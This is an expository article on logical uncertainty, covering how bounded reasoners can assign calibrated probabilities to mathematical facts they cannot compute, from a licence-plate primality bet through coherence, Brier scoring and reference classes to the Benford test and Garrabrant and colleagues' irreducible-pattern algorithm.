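# Logical uncertainty and efficient predictors: how bounded reasoners can assign probabilities to facts they cannot compute

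## Why would a reasoner need a probability for a fact that logic already settles?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that a reasoner has enough information to settle, but not enough computation. For example, the definition of π determines all of its digits, the value of a large number determines whether it is prime, and the text of a long program determines what it will print. A person or machine with limited time may still not know the answers. The theory of logical uncertainty is about which probabilities such a reasoner should give to the possible answers and how an algorithm could produce them. It draws on probability theory, mathematical logic and complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require.

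The statistician I. J. Good noticed in 1950 that the ordinary laws of probability don't allow for doubt about facts that logic already settles, and philosophers took up the problem again from the 1960s on. The main formal theories came much later. They are optimal polynomial-time estimators, which are the most accurate of the fast prediction algorithms; logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market; and heuristic estimation, which derives an estimate from the structure of the question. Complexity theory also provides proofs about what no fast algorithm can achieve.

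Most people assign probabilities to facts that logic already settles, without noticing that they do. Yuan (2016) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that people asked for the 10^100th digit of π give each of the ten digits a chance of about one in ten. That digit isn't random, but nobody has the resources to compute it, and nobody has even proved that the ten digits turn up equally often in π.

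### A number on a licence plate

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces the subject with a bet. Two friends are out walking when a car passes with the licence plate 7614829. One offers to bet at odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite (a product of smaller numbers), so the other wins ten units if it is prime and loses one unit if it is composite. The friend offering the bet is not especially good at mental arithmetic and has almost certainly never seen the car before, so the offer gives no hint about the answer. The other friend cannot test a seven-digit number for primality mentally either, but can do some easier arithmetic.

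By the prime number theorem, roughly one in every ln N whole numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the plate, ln N is about 15.85, which gives a probability of 6.3%. The plate ends in 9, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it. Its digits add up to 37, which is not a multiple of 3, so 3 does not divide it either. Now every prime above 5 lies among the numbers that escape all three divisors, and those numbers make up 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of all whole numbers. The same primes are crowded into a smaller space, and their share of it is higher by the inverse factor:

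1/ln 7614829 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.237

Kosoy rounds the first term down to 0.06 before multiplying and so arrives at 22%; without the rounding the estimate is close to 24%.

The bettor could keep testing larger primes. Each prime p that fails to divide the number multiplies the estimate by p/(p − 1). The estimate reaches 52.5% after all the primes below 100 have failed, and 63.6% after all 57 primes below 271. The next prime, 271, does divide the number (7614829 = 271 × 28099), so the estimate drops to 0.

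The earlier steps were not mistaken. Giving a probability of 63.6% to a number that proves composite is no more a mistake than forecasting rain before a dry day. The fair test is calibration, meaning whether about 64 in 100 claims given that probability are true. The multiplying rule does have a fault, however. It treats divisibility by different primes as independent, which is accurate for small primes but not for those near the number's square root. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so a number of this size that is not divisible by any of the 402 primes up to 2,753 is certainly prime, yet the rule would give it a probability of only about 89%.

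### What the bettor does with the estimate

If p is the probability that the number is prime, accepting the bet brings 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 units on average, so the bettor should accept when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. An estimate based only on the number's size is 6.3%, which is too low to justify accepting. Noticing that the number is odd doubles the estimate, which raises it above the threshold.

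The estimate also determines how much further calculation is worth. A bettor who learned the answer before deciding would accept only if the number were prime, and would win 10p units on average. At p = 23.7%, that is 2.37 units, compared with 1.60 for accepting without knowing the answer. A complete primality test is therefore worth at most the difference, 0.76 units, to the bettor at that point.

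| What the bettor has found out | Probability of "prime" | Average result of accepting | Added value of knowing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the number only | 6.3% | −0.31 (refuse) | 0.63 |
| It is odd | 12.6% | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it | 23.7% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| No prime below 100 divides it | 52.5% | 4.77 | 0.48 |
| No prime below 271 divides it | 63.6% | 6.00 | 0.36 |
| 271 divides it | 0% | −1 (refuse) | 0 |

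Suppose a friend with a calculator charges 0.8 units for a full test. The bettor who knows only that the number is odd should pay, but the bettor who has also tried 3 and 5 should not. Knowing the answer is worth the most, 0.91 units, when the estimate is exactly at the break-even point, because the decision is least clear there.

Doing only part of the calculation is also worth something to the bettor. Once 2, 3 and 5 are ruled out as divisors, the chance that 7 divides the number is one in seven, and finding that it does would save the bettor from losing a unit. Dividing by 7 is therefore worth about 0.14 units, nearly a fifth of the value of the complete test, which could take up to 399 divisions. If 7 is not a divisor, trying 11 is worth 0.09 units, and if 11 is not one either, trying 13 is worth 0.08. If each division has a small fixed cost, the bettor should do a few and then bet.

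The statistician Leonard Savage raised the general problem in 1967, in a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking quoted at the start of his own discussion. Savage pointed out that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of personal probability, even if computing it cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for this cost without falling into paradox. The obstacle appears in the last column of the table, which is zero throughout for a reasoner who already has every answer. A theory of such reasoners therefore cannot represent a reason to calculate or to stop. The problem is still largely open. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) list solving it among the things a good method should do, and concede that their own algorithm does not choose what to think about.

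Mathematicians face the bettor's choice when they decide which conjecture deserves years of work. In the discussion under Yuan's article, David Corfield quotes John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. By Morgan's account, experts had no consensus on whether it was true until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture and gathered evidence for the broader one. A consensus in favour then formed, although Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on the original claim. Morgan calls this paradoxical, but it is reasonable enough if evidence short of proof can change a degree of belief in an unproved statement.

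### Missing information and missing computation

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the two sources of uncertainty with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see. Someone has to look at the coin to resolve this. The observer may also know the input but still be unsure of the output, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Since they already have all the information that determines the answer, only further reasoning can reduce their uncertainty.

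If mud covered the last digit of the licence plate, the bettor would be missing information. Ten numbers would fit the visible digits, and wiping off the mud would show which was right. When the plate is clean, the bettor has all the information that bears on the answer but is still unsure.

Logical and empirical uncertainty usually occur together. If the friend had a table of factors, the offer of 10 to 1 would itself be evidence that the number is composite, and the bettor would have to estimate what the friend knew as well as what the arithmetic implied. The example assumes the friend is guessing so that only the logical uncertainty matters.

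Classical Bayesian probability measures a degree of confidence, but it covers only uncertainty that comes from missing information. A number is either prime or not, which leads to the objection that the only possible probabilities are 0 and 1. That is true for a reasoner with unlimited time, but the bettor has to answer before the car is out of sight.

### Logical omniscience

The laws of probability require a probability of 0 or 1 for any fact that logic settles. If A implies B, then B is true whenever A is, so B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, in the logician's sense that the first is never true without the second. A reasoner who obeys the law must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. This result assumes logical omniscience, meaning that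 the reasoner already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs.

The Dutch book argument, a defence of the probability laws, makes the assumption harder to drop. The argument is that a bookmaker can offer a reasoner who breaks the laws a set of bets that the reasoner will accept and is bound to lose. But the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that, in the classical version, the bookmaker needs only to know some logical fact that the reasoner does not. Anyone who has seen 271 × 28099 worked out can take a unit from the reasoner with certainty. To be safe from every such bookmaker, the reasoner would have to know every factorisation in advance.

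Some philosophers count logical omniscience as part of ideal rationality. A limited reasoner cannot act on that ideal. Under it, the bettor should refuse the bet because the number is composite, but only someone who already has the factors could follow that advice. Hacking and later writers instead apply the law about implications only after the reasoner has proved the implication. This removes the conflict, but it does not give the bettor the probability they need before a proof is found.

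Logicians have an exact version of the assumption. Take a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and give each sentence in its language a probability. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call the assignment coherent when it meets these conditions:

- every theorem has probability 1;
- whenever the theory proves that two sentences are not both true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities.

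In a coherent assignment, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and every sentence the theory refutes has probability 0. For any computation that halts, a record of its steps can serve as a proof in Peano arithmetic of what it outputs. A coherent assignment therefore gives probability 1 to the correct output of every halting computation, even if the computation takes a billion years.

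Doubt remains only about sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment of probabilities amounts to a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways of giving every sentence a truth value. Yuan explains that, for Peano arithmetic, this mixture captures uncertainty about which of the mathematical structures that satisfy the axioms is the true system of whole numbers. Provable sentences hold in all of those structures, so the mixture gives them probability 1.

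Kosoy compares the claim about the plate with the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Under those axioms, coherent probabilities can be strictly between 0 and 1 for the continuum hypothesis but not for the claim about the plate. This is nearly the reverse of what a bettor wants, because a few hundred divisions would settle a bet on the plate, while no calculation could ever settle one on the continuum hypothesis. The claim that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) falls between the two. A search might one day turn up a counterexample, but no one can say in advance how long it would take to settle the matter, or whether a proof exists.

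No algorithm, however slow, can achieve coherence either. Suppose some algorithm could compute a coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic to any desired accuracy. Then we could write a program q that obtains its own source code, a standard device in computability theory, and uses the algorithm to compute the probability of "q outputs 0" to within 1/4. If the computed value is above 1/2, q outputs 1; otherwise q outputs 0. The program always halts, so Peano arithmetic proves what it outputs. If q outputs 1, the coherent assignment gives "q outputs 0" probability 0, but the computed value was above 1/2. If q outputs 0, the assignment gives it probability 1, but the computed value was at most 1/2. In both cases the computed value is off by more than 1/4, so no such algorithm exists.

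Algorithms exist whose probabilities approach a coherent assignment as they run longer, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this guarantees little. Such an algorithm could give a sentence any probability until it finds a proof or refutation, and then correct itself. For example, it could assign 99% to "7614829 is prime" until it divides the number by 271, and still be coherent in the limit. A useful standard has to constrain the probabilities a reasoner assigns before it finds a proof or refutation.

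### How complexity theory describes a limited reasoner

Mental arithmetic is too vague a limit for a theory, so the usual replacement is polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. For a question about a number, n is the number of digits. Trial division may have to test divisors up to the number's square root. Every two extra digits make that range ten times larger, so it eventually outgrows any fixed power of n. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a primality test that does run in polynomial time, so a computer can easily answer the question about the plate that is hard for a pedestrian. But no one has published a polynomial-time method for finding a number's factors on an ordinary computer.

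A single question is not enough to tell good algorithms from bad ones, since a program that always outputs 0% is perfect on 7614829. Kosoy therefore uses distributional problems, each of which consists of a set of questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution that gives how often each question comes up. The 24% estimate already assumed a distribution in which all numbers of about the plate's size were equally likely. If every plate in a town were the product of two large primes, the same arithmetic would give similar estimates, all of them far too high. A predictor is an algorithm that takes a question and outputs a probability for "yes". Kosoy scores it by its average squared error over the distribution, known as the Brier score.

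Since any program can store the answers to finitely many questions, we compare predictors as k grows and ignore differences that vanish fast enough. An error ε(k) is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every power of k, meaning that k^d × ε(k) tends to 0 for each fixed d. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible, but 1/k^10 is not, because multiplying it by k^11 gives k, which grows without bound. This definition suits polynomial-time computation because repeating an attempt a polynomial number of times cannot turn a negligible chance of success into a non-negligible one.

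Some results also give the algorithm advice, a short string that depends on the size of the input but not on the particular question. An example would be a table of primes printed in advance and used for all seven-digit plates. Kosoy interprets advice as the result of slow work done beforehand, which lets the algorithm answer quickly when the question arrives. This interpretation doesn't always fit, because the definition allows strings that no program could compute. A uniform algorithm is a single program that handles inputs of every size without advice.

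Better algorithms can make a hard question easy, as happened with primality. The main reason to expect that some settled facts will remain infeasible to compute is the belief that one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute it but no such algorithm can reverse it, even using random choices. More exactly, if x is drawn at random from all strings of k bits and an algorithm S is given only f(x), the probability that S finds an input with the same value, so that f(S(f(x))) = f(x), must be negligible for every polynomial-time S. Multiplication of two large primes is the familiar candidate. Multiplying 271 by 28099 takes a moment on paper, but factoring the product took 58 divisions, and for primes of many hundreds of digits no known factoring method on ordinary computers finishes in a practical time.

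If f is one-way and never gives two inputs the same value, then f(x) determines every bit of x. But Kosoy uses such functions to construct yes-or-no questions with settled answers on which no polynomial-time predictor beats a constant answer of 1/2 by more than a negligible amount. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do. A proof would also resolve the best-known open problem in complexity theory by showing that P differs from NP.

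## What makes such a probability right or wrong?

A frequentist defines a probability as the share of repeated trials in which something happens. On that definition, a 24% chance that 7614829 is prime makes no sense, because, as Kosoy notes, a single settled fact has no frequency other than 0 or 1. But the bettor can repeat the method on other numbers. Of a thousand plates with numbers of about this size, about 267 will not be divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the bettor will give each of those a 24% chance of being prime. About 63 of them should be prime. Although each number is already either prime or not, the method would be at fault if only 10 were prime, or as many as 150.

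On this view, whether a probability is right or wrong depends on the method that produced it, and that method applies to a whole class of questions. Researchers have proposed several standards for such methods, and some are much easier to meet than they look.

### Obeying the axioms as far as one has reasoned

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) keeps the axioms of probability but changes what counts as possible. A case remains possible for a person until that person rules it out, even if it is logically impossible. Gaifman (2004) similarly required the axioms to hold only within a limited set of sentences, and only for the logical relations the reasoner can establish among them.

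Suppose the bettor has divided by 2, 3 and 5 and sees that three cases remain. The number may be prime, its smallest prime factor may lie between 7 and 97, or its smallest prime factor may be 101 or more. The multiplying rule gives these cases 24%, 55% and 21%, which add up to 100%. If the bettor had given the last case 30% instead, a bookmaker could sell the bettor a ticket on each case for a total of 1.09 units and pay out only 1 unit, because exactly one ticket wins. The bookmaker would need no arithmetic the bettor lacked, so the bettor has made a real mistake, which the restricted axioms forbid.

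They rule out little else. A bettor who assigned the three cases probabilities of 1%, 1% and 98% would also satisfy them, because those figures contradict nothing the bettor has worked out so far.

### Convergence with unlimited time

Other authors begin with an ideal coherent distribution and ask a limited reasoner to approach it. Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds such a distribution by drawing sentences at random, one at a time and short ones more often than long ones, and keeping each sentence that doesn't contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is kept or follows from the kept sentences. No program can recognise every contradiction in advance, but Demski shows that a program can approximate these probabilities.

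Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a distribution under which evidence can confirm general claims, such as "all ravens are black". They rely on two conditions. A general claim that might be true must start above zero, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. And its probability must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n cases all hold, a requirement that they name after Gaifman. Once n cases have held, the probability of the general claim is

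P(all cases hold) / P(the first n cases hold)

and this ratio tends to 1, because the denominator sinks towards the numerator. If the general claim starts at 1% and the first thousand cases together had a probability of 2%, their success raises the claim to 50%.

Hutter and colleagues prove that distributions with these properties exist, but such distributions are an ideal, and for claims about whole numbers this ideal is even further out of a limited reasoner's reach than coherence is. If no odd number is perfect, then this can be proved in arithmetic for each odd number separately, so every finite set of cases has probability 1. Gaifman's condition then requires the general claim to have probability 1 too, whether or not anyone could ever prove it.

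The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published a more practical proposal by Paul Christiano. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), he suggested a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations. The main difficulty was to relax the requirement of logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner to meet it, without losing useful inferences.

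In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) classify Demski's and Christiano's work as methods whose probabilities obey more and more of the axioms as computing time grows. A program that answers 1/2 to everything until it finds a proof or a refutation also converges for every sentence that the axioms settle. For Peano arithmetic, no program can compute from a sentence how long this search might take, because it could then also decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible. More ambitious schemes have the same problem. *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes*, an online post, sketches a system that would converge on the truth about the whole numbers, but states that no computable function can estimate how long this would take.

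Even the limit can be a poor guide. A comment on *Results from MIRI's December workshop* considers a property Q that holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. A reasoner who knows only this about Q should presumably give 90% probability to the claim that an arbitrary n in that range has Q. Demski's distribution gives about 50%. The 90% statement is consistent with both "n has Q" and "n does not have Q", so the random process keeps whichever sentence it draws first, and the frequency does not affect which one that is. The resulting distribution is still coherent, so coherence doesn't force a reasoner to learn from frequencies.

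In a table with a row for each question and a column for each day of thinking, convergence requires each row to end in the right value. The bettor needs a condition on a column, because the bet falls due on a particular day and the next bet will be on a different question. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore take the limit down a column instead of along a row, following a single assignment of probabilities through a sequence of questions.

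### Scoring a class of questions

Take a class of questions of which 25% have the answer "yes", and a predictor that gives the same probability p to all of them. Under the Brier score, a quarter of the questions cost (1 − p)² each and the rest cost p² each, so the average is

0.25 × (1 − p)² + 0.75 × p² = 0.1875 + (p − 0.25)²

If a predictor gives the same probability p every time, its lowest average squared error is 0.1875, at p = 0.25. Always saying 0.5 or always saying 0 gives 0.25, and computing all the answers gives 0. The program that waits for proofs scores 0.25 on each question it has not settled, which is worse than a predictor that knows only the frequency.

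A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they hold. The Brier score is proper, but some natural alternatives are not. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and truth, a constant forecast of p would have an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.5p on this class, so the best policy would be to call every claim false. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, is also proper, and the best constant forecast under it is also 0.25. It differs from the Brier score in how it penalizes bad forecasts. Always saying 0.5 gives an average penalty of 0.69, while always saying 0 gives an infinite penalty because a quarter of the claims are true.

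The squared error measures how much a bettor loses by not knowing the answers. Suppose tickets that pay 1 unit if a claim is true are sold at prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the predictor buys whenever the price is below p. If the claim is true, the predictor forgoes (1 − p)²/2 on average by not buying the tickets priced above p. If the claim is false, it loses p²/2 on average by buying the tickets priced below p. The Brier score is thus twice the average loss compared with someone who knows the answers. Kosoy also chose it because it extends to questions with numerical answers, where the single guess with the least squared error is the mean.

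### What calibration leaves out

Calibration alone is a weaker requirement. Kosoy's version requires that, among all the questions to which a predictor assigns a probability between a and b, the share of true answers also lie between a and b, up to an error that vanishes as the questions grow. A predictor that assigns 0.25 to every question in the class above is perfectly calibrated, although it never distinguishes between questions.

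This table uses the licence plates to compare four methods more fully. All four are close to calibrated for numbers about as large as the one on the plate. The last column shows the average winnings per plate at the friend's odds of 10 to 1, not counting the effort of the arithmetic.

| Method | Probabilities of "prime" | Brier score | Winnings per plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the size only | 6.3% for every number | 0.059 | 0 |
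| Divide by 2, 3 and 5 | 23.7% for 27% of numbers, 0% for the rest | 0.048 | 0.43 |
| Divide by all primes below 100 | 52.5% for 12% of numbers, 0% for the rest | 0.030 | 0.57 |
| Test completely | 100% or 0% | 0 | 0.63 |

A bettor who looks only at the size refuses every bet, because 6.3% is below the break-even point of 9.1%. The forecasts are calibrated, but the bettor earns nothing from them.

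Miscalibration is also easy to correct. If a quarter of the claims that a predictor rates at 50% are true, it can output 25% instead with no further computation. In the formula for the constant forecast, this removes the term (p − 0.25)² and leaves 0.1875, which the predictor can reduce only by separating true claims from false ones. A fast predictor with the lowest Brier score any fast predictor can reach must therefore be very nearly calibrated, since otherwise relabelling its outputs would lower the score further, but a calibrated predictor need not have a low score.

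### Which class does a question belong to?

The Brier score depends on the class of claims over which it is averaged, and every claim belongs to many classes. For example, 7614829 is odd, ends in 9 and is a multiple of 271. Primes make up 6.3% of the numbers near it, 12.6% of the odd ones, 15.8% of those that end in 9, and none of the multiples of 271. Choosing among such frequencies is the reference-class problem. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separates it from the problem of respecting logical relations between claims. A reasoner may know that 90% of similar claims have been true, but still has to work out which claims count as similar.

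A limited reasoner needs a class somewhere between "all numbers" and "this number". The narrowest class doesn't help, because it contains only the plate itself and its frequency of primes is 0. The frequentist's objection amounts to insisting on that class. Complexity theory suggests that a class is the right one when no efficient rule picks out a part of it with a different frequency.

Suppose the answers to a list of questions alternate between "yes" and "no". Half the answers are "yes", so a predictor that always says 50% is calibrated. But the simple rule "take every second question" selects only questions whose answer is "yes", so the whole list is the wrong class. "Divisible by 3" is a rule of the same kind for the numbers near the plate. By contrast, suppose someone multiplies two random primes of several hundred digits each and asks whether the smaller one leaves a remainder of 1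 or 3 when divided by 4. About half of all primes leave each remainder, and nobody has published an efficient rule that finds products for which the odds are noticeably different, so 50% is the best answer anyone can currently defend.

This criterion largely resolves the conflict between classes. Suppose 30% of the claims in one class are true and 60% in another, a fast program can recognise each class, and both classes meet the criterion. A fast program can then recognise their overlap too. If the overlap contained many claims, the criterion would require it to be both 30% true and 60% true, which is impossible. Two such classes can therefore share only a few claims.

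The word "few" matters because the argument is about frequencies and does not apply to a single claim. The rule "Is the number equal to 7614829?" is very fast, and it picks out a single case from a class, so the frequency in that part is 0 or 1. To exclude such rules, Garrabrant and colleagues allow for chance by letting the frequency in a part differ from that of the class by an amount that grows with the length of the rule and shrinks with the number of cases. Their algorithm looks for a class that is simple to describe and passes these tests for pseudorandomness.

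The right class also depends on the time available. For a bettor who has time only to check the last digit, the right class is the numbers ending in 9 and the right answer is 15.8%. A bettor with time to run a polynomial-time primality test can split that class into primes and composites, so the only right answers are 0% and 100%. Proving that a class is right requires proving that no efficient rule divides it, which is usually beyond current mathematics. In practice, a reasoner relies on having searched for such a rule without finding one.

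This leaves room for careful people to disagree. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a future in which mathematicians would publish "semi-rigorous" proofs, attaching a probability to a result when full certainty cost too much. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproven statements and points out that semi-rigorous proofs would be inherently subjective.

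### Should every sentence have a probability?

A Brier score compares a forecast with a truth value, but Kosoy doubts that every mathematical sentence has a truth value that could settle a bet. Kosoy has this doubt about the claim that no odd number is perfect, and even more about the continuum hypothesis. Even a proof that no odd number is perfect would settle a bet only for people who are certain that its axioms are consistent. Kosoy suggests that, for the more abstract theories, people know the axioms are consistent only from experience. Kosoy finds it much less clear that probabilities for such sentences mean anything, and builds the theory on classes of questions instead of the sentences of a formal language.

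There are still good reasons for a theory to cover every sentence. Mathematicians hold degrees of belief in conjectures without knowing whether a proof exists. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) recall that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A theory that covered only the sentences the axioms prove or refute would not have helped them decide whether to do so, because no program can determine which sentences of arithmetic those are. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which is known to be impossible, by searching for a proof or refutation of each sentence it identified.

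A formal language can also contain sentences about the world, such as "the first observation is a 1", which the axioms of arithmetic don't settle. A reasoner that learns from observation must give these sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues want the same for every sentence that the theory neither proves nor disproves, so that the reasoner can later update on the sentence or its negation as a new fact. Their logical induction criterion applies to all sentences.

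*Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes* takes a position in between, proposing a system that covers every statement about the whole numbers but not the continuum hypothesis. There is a good argument for drawing the line there. Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. A bet on its consistency could still be lost, though, because a search through its proofs would eventually find any contradiction. No such search could settle a bet on the continuum hypothesis. Methods due to Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen show that adding the hypothesis, or its negation, to the usual axioms of set theory yields no new theorems about the whole numbers, so a reasoner who gives it no probability loses no guidance about what any computation will output.

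## How can a program learn the right odds for questions it cannot answer?

When no fast rule can pick out the questions in a class that are more likely to have the answer "yes", the right probability of "yes" for each question is the frequency of "yes" in the class. A program that follows this principle has to find the class and its frequency from questions it has already answered. Garrabrant and colleagues devised a test of this ability, called the Benford test, and an algorithm that passes it.

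### A digit that nobody is likely to learn

In many collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. *A local Benford Law for a class of arithmetic sequences* (Cai, Hildebrand and Li, 2018) recounts that the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in tables of logarithms in 1881. Some fifty years later, the physicist Frank Benford found it in data ranging from the areas of rivers to street addresses. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9.

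*The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (Berger and Hill, 2019) explains that the law is a theorem for the powers of 3. A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. The logarithm of 3^n is n × log₁₀ 3, and log₁₀ 3 is irrational. Hermann Weyl proved that the multiples of an irrational number have fractional parts that spread evenly between 0 and 1, so in the long run 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with 1.

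The Benford test uses powers of 3 that are too large to compute. In up-arrow notation, one arrow stands for an ordinary power, so 3↑3 = 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below

Finding the first digit of 3^m requires log₁₀ 3 to slightly more decimal places than m has digits. For a tower of four threes, fifteen places are enough to show that the first digit is 1. A tower of five requires about 3.6 trillion places. For a tower of six, the number of places needed itself has trillions of digits. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. Someone who must quickly estimate the probability that it is 1 can only treat the number as a typical power of 3 and answer log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%.

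This answer relies on the conjecture that the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where n counts the arrows, obey Benford's law. These numbers are a tiny subset of the powers of 3, and the first digits in a subset can have different frequencies from those in the whole set. The law is unproven even for some sequences that grow much more slowly, such as 2^(2^n), which Cai and colleagues describe as an open problem. Berger and Hill show that repeated squaring produces a sequence that obeys the law from almost every starting point, but 10 is an exception, since 100, 10,000 and all the later squares begin with 1. If the rule is to square and add 1, no known theory can determine whether the sequence 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and so on obeys the law. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their test assumes the law for 3↑ⁿ3, but any other sequence that grows fast enough and obeys the law would work as well.

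### Patterns that no fast program can exploit

Although 30.1% is the right overall frequency for a first digit of 1, a bettor who knows the previous digit can do much better than always giving those odds. *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences* (He, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2018) lists the first digits of the first fifty powers of 3, which begin 3, 9, 2, 8, 2, 7, 2, 6, 1, 5. Thirteen of the fifty are 1s, roughly as Benford's law predicts, but each digit depends strongly on the one before. Tripling a number that begins with 1 gives one that begins with 3, 4 or 5, so two 1s never come in a row. After a 4 or a 5, the next digit is always 1.

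Garrabrant and colleagues call a class without such regularities an irreducible pattern. They number all the sentences in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and set a time limit T(N) for sentence number N. T can be any increasing function that stays between N and 3↑ᵏN for some fixed number of arrows k. The limit can be very large, but the numbers in the Benford test eventually exceed it. A class S is an infinite set of sentences, each provable or refutable from the axioms, whose members some program can recognise within the time limit.

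S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if every part of it that a short, fast program can select has a frequency of true sentences close to p. More exactly, there must be a constant c such that, for every program W and every m from 3 upwards, the first m sentences of S that W selects satisfy

|r(m, W) − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m

Here r(m, W) is the share of those m sentences that the axioms prove, and K(W) is the length of W in bits. If c × K(W) is 1, the margin is 12 percentage points for 100 sentences, 1.5 points for 10,000 and 0.16 points for a million.

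The margin comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running count of coin flips strays from its average. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of online posts that preceded the paper, notes that a margin that shrank any faster as m grew would exclude genuine coins. Longer programs get a wider margin because there are more of them, and some will select lucky streaks. The factor K(W) also makes storing answers useless. A program could select m true sentences from a list, but the length of the list in bits would be roughly proportional to m, and the margin would soon exceed 100%.

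In the 2015 preprint, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a biased coin would pass. There are at most 4^L programs with at least L but fewer than 2L bits. Each has a chance of at most ε^L of exceeding its margin, where ε shrinks as c grows, so the chance that any of them does is at most (4ε)^L. The sum of these bounds over L = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on tends to 0 as c grows. So if coin flips decided which sentences were provable, a suitable c would exist with probability 1.

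The powers of 3 don't meet the definition. The rule "select n if 3^(n−1) begins with 1" is short and fast, and none of the powers 3^n it selects begins with 1. The frequency among the selected powers therefore stays 30.1 percentage points below the expected frequency however many we check, while the margin the definition allows shrinks toward zero. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no such rule exists for 3↑ⁿ3. This is a stronger conjecture than Benford's law, which concerns only the frequency in the whole sequence.

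### The test and its general form

A program passes the Benford test if it answers question N within a time limit R(N), somewhat longer than T(N), and its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. A program can pass by storing the number 0.30103. The generalised Benford test prevents this by requiring a single program to converge to the right p on every irreducible pattern, without being given the patterns or their frequencies.

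An early version of the test shows why the program must also find the right class. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* originally used the Ackermann numbers, the nth of which is n↑ⁿn. When n is a power of 10, such as 100 or 1,000, so is n↑ⁿn, which means its first digit is 1. The right probability for a first digit of 1 was 100% for those values of n and presumably 30.1% for the others. Using 3↑ⁿ3 simplifies the test because the same probability is right throughout, but a program that passes the generalised version can handle both sequences if the conjectures about them are true.

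### How the algorithm searches for a class

To answer question N, the algorithm tries the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It also considers every program shorter than log N bits that accepts N within the time limit. Each of these programs defines a class to which the question belongs. For a candidate P, the algorithm pairs a reference class X, from which P might be the frequency, with a test class Y, which might show that P is wrong. It then does the following:

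1. It goes through the questions up to N in order and picks out those that belong to both classes.
2. It spends up to T(N) steps trying to prove or refute each of them, and stops at the first one it cannot settle.
3. It counts the Q questions it has settled and works out the share F of them that are true.
4. It gives the pair a score:

B(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)) )

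For each candidate probability and each test class, the algorithm takes the lowest score among the reference classes. The candidate's score is the highest of these across all test classes, and the algorithm returns the candidate with the lowest score. It thus judges each probability by the strongest evidence against it and picks the one for which that evidence is weakest.

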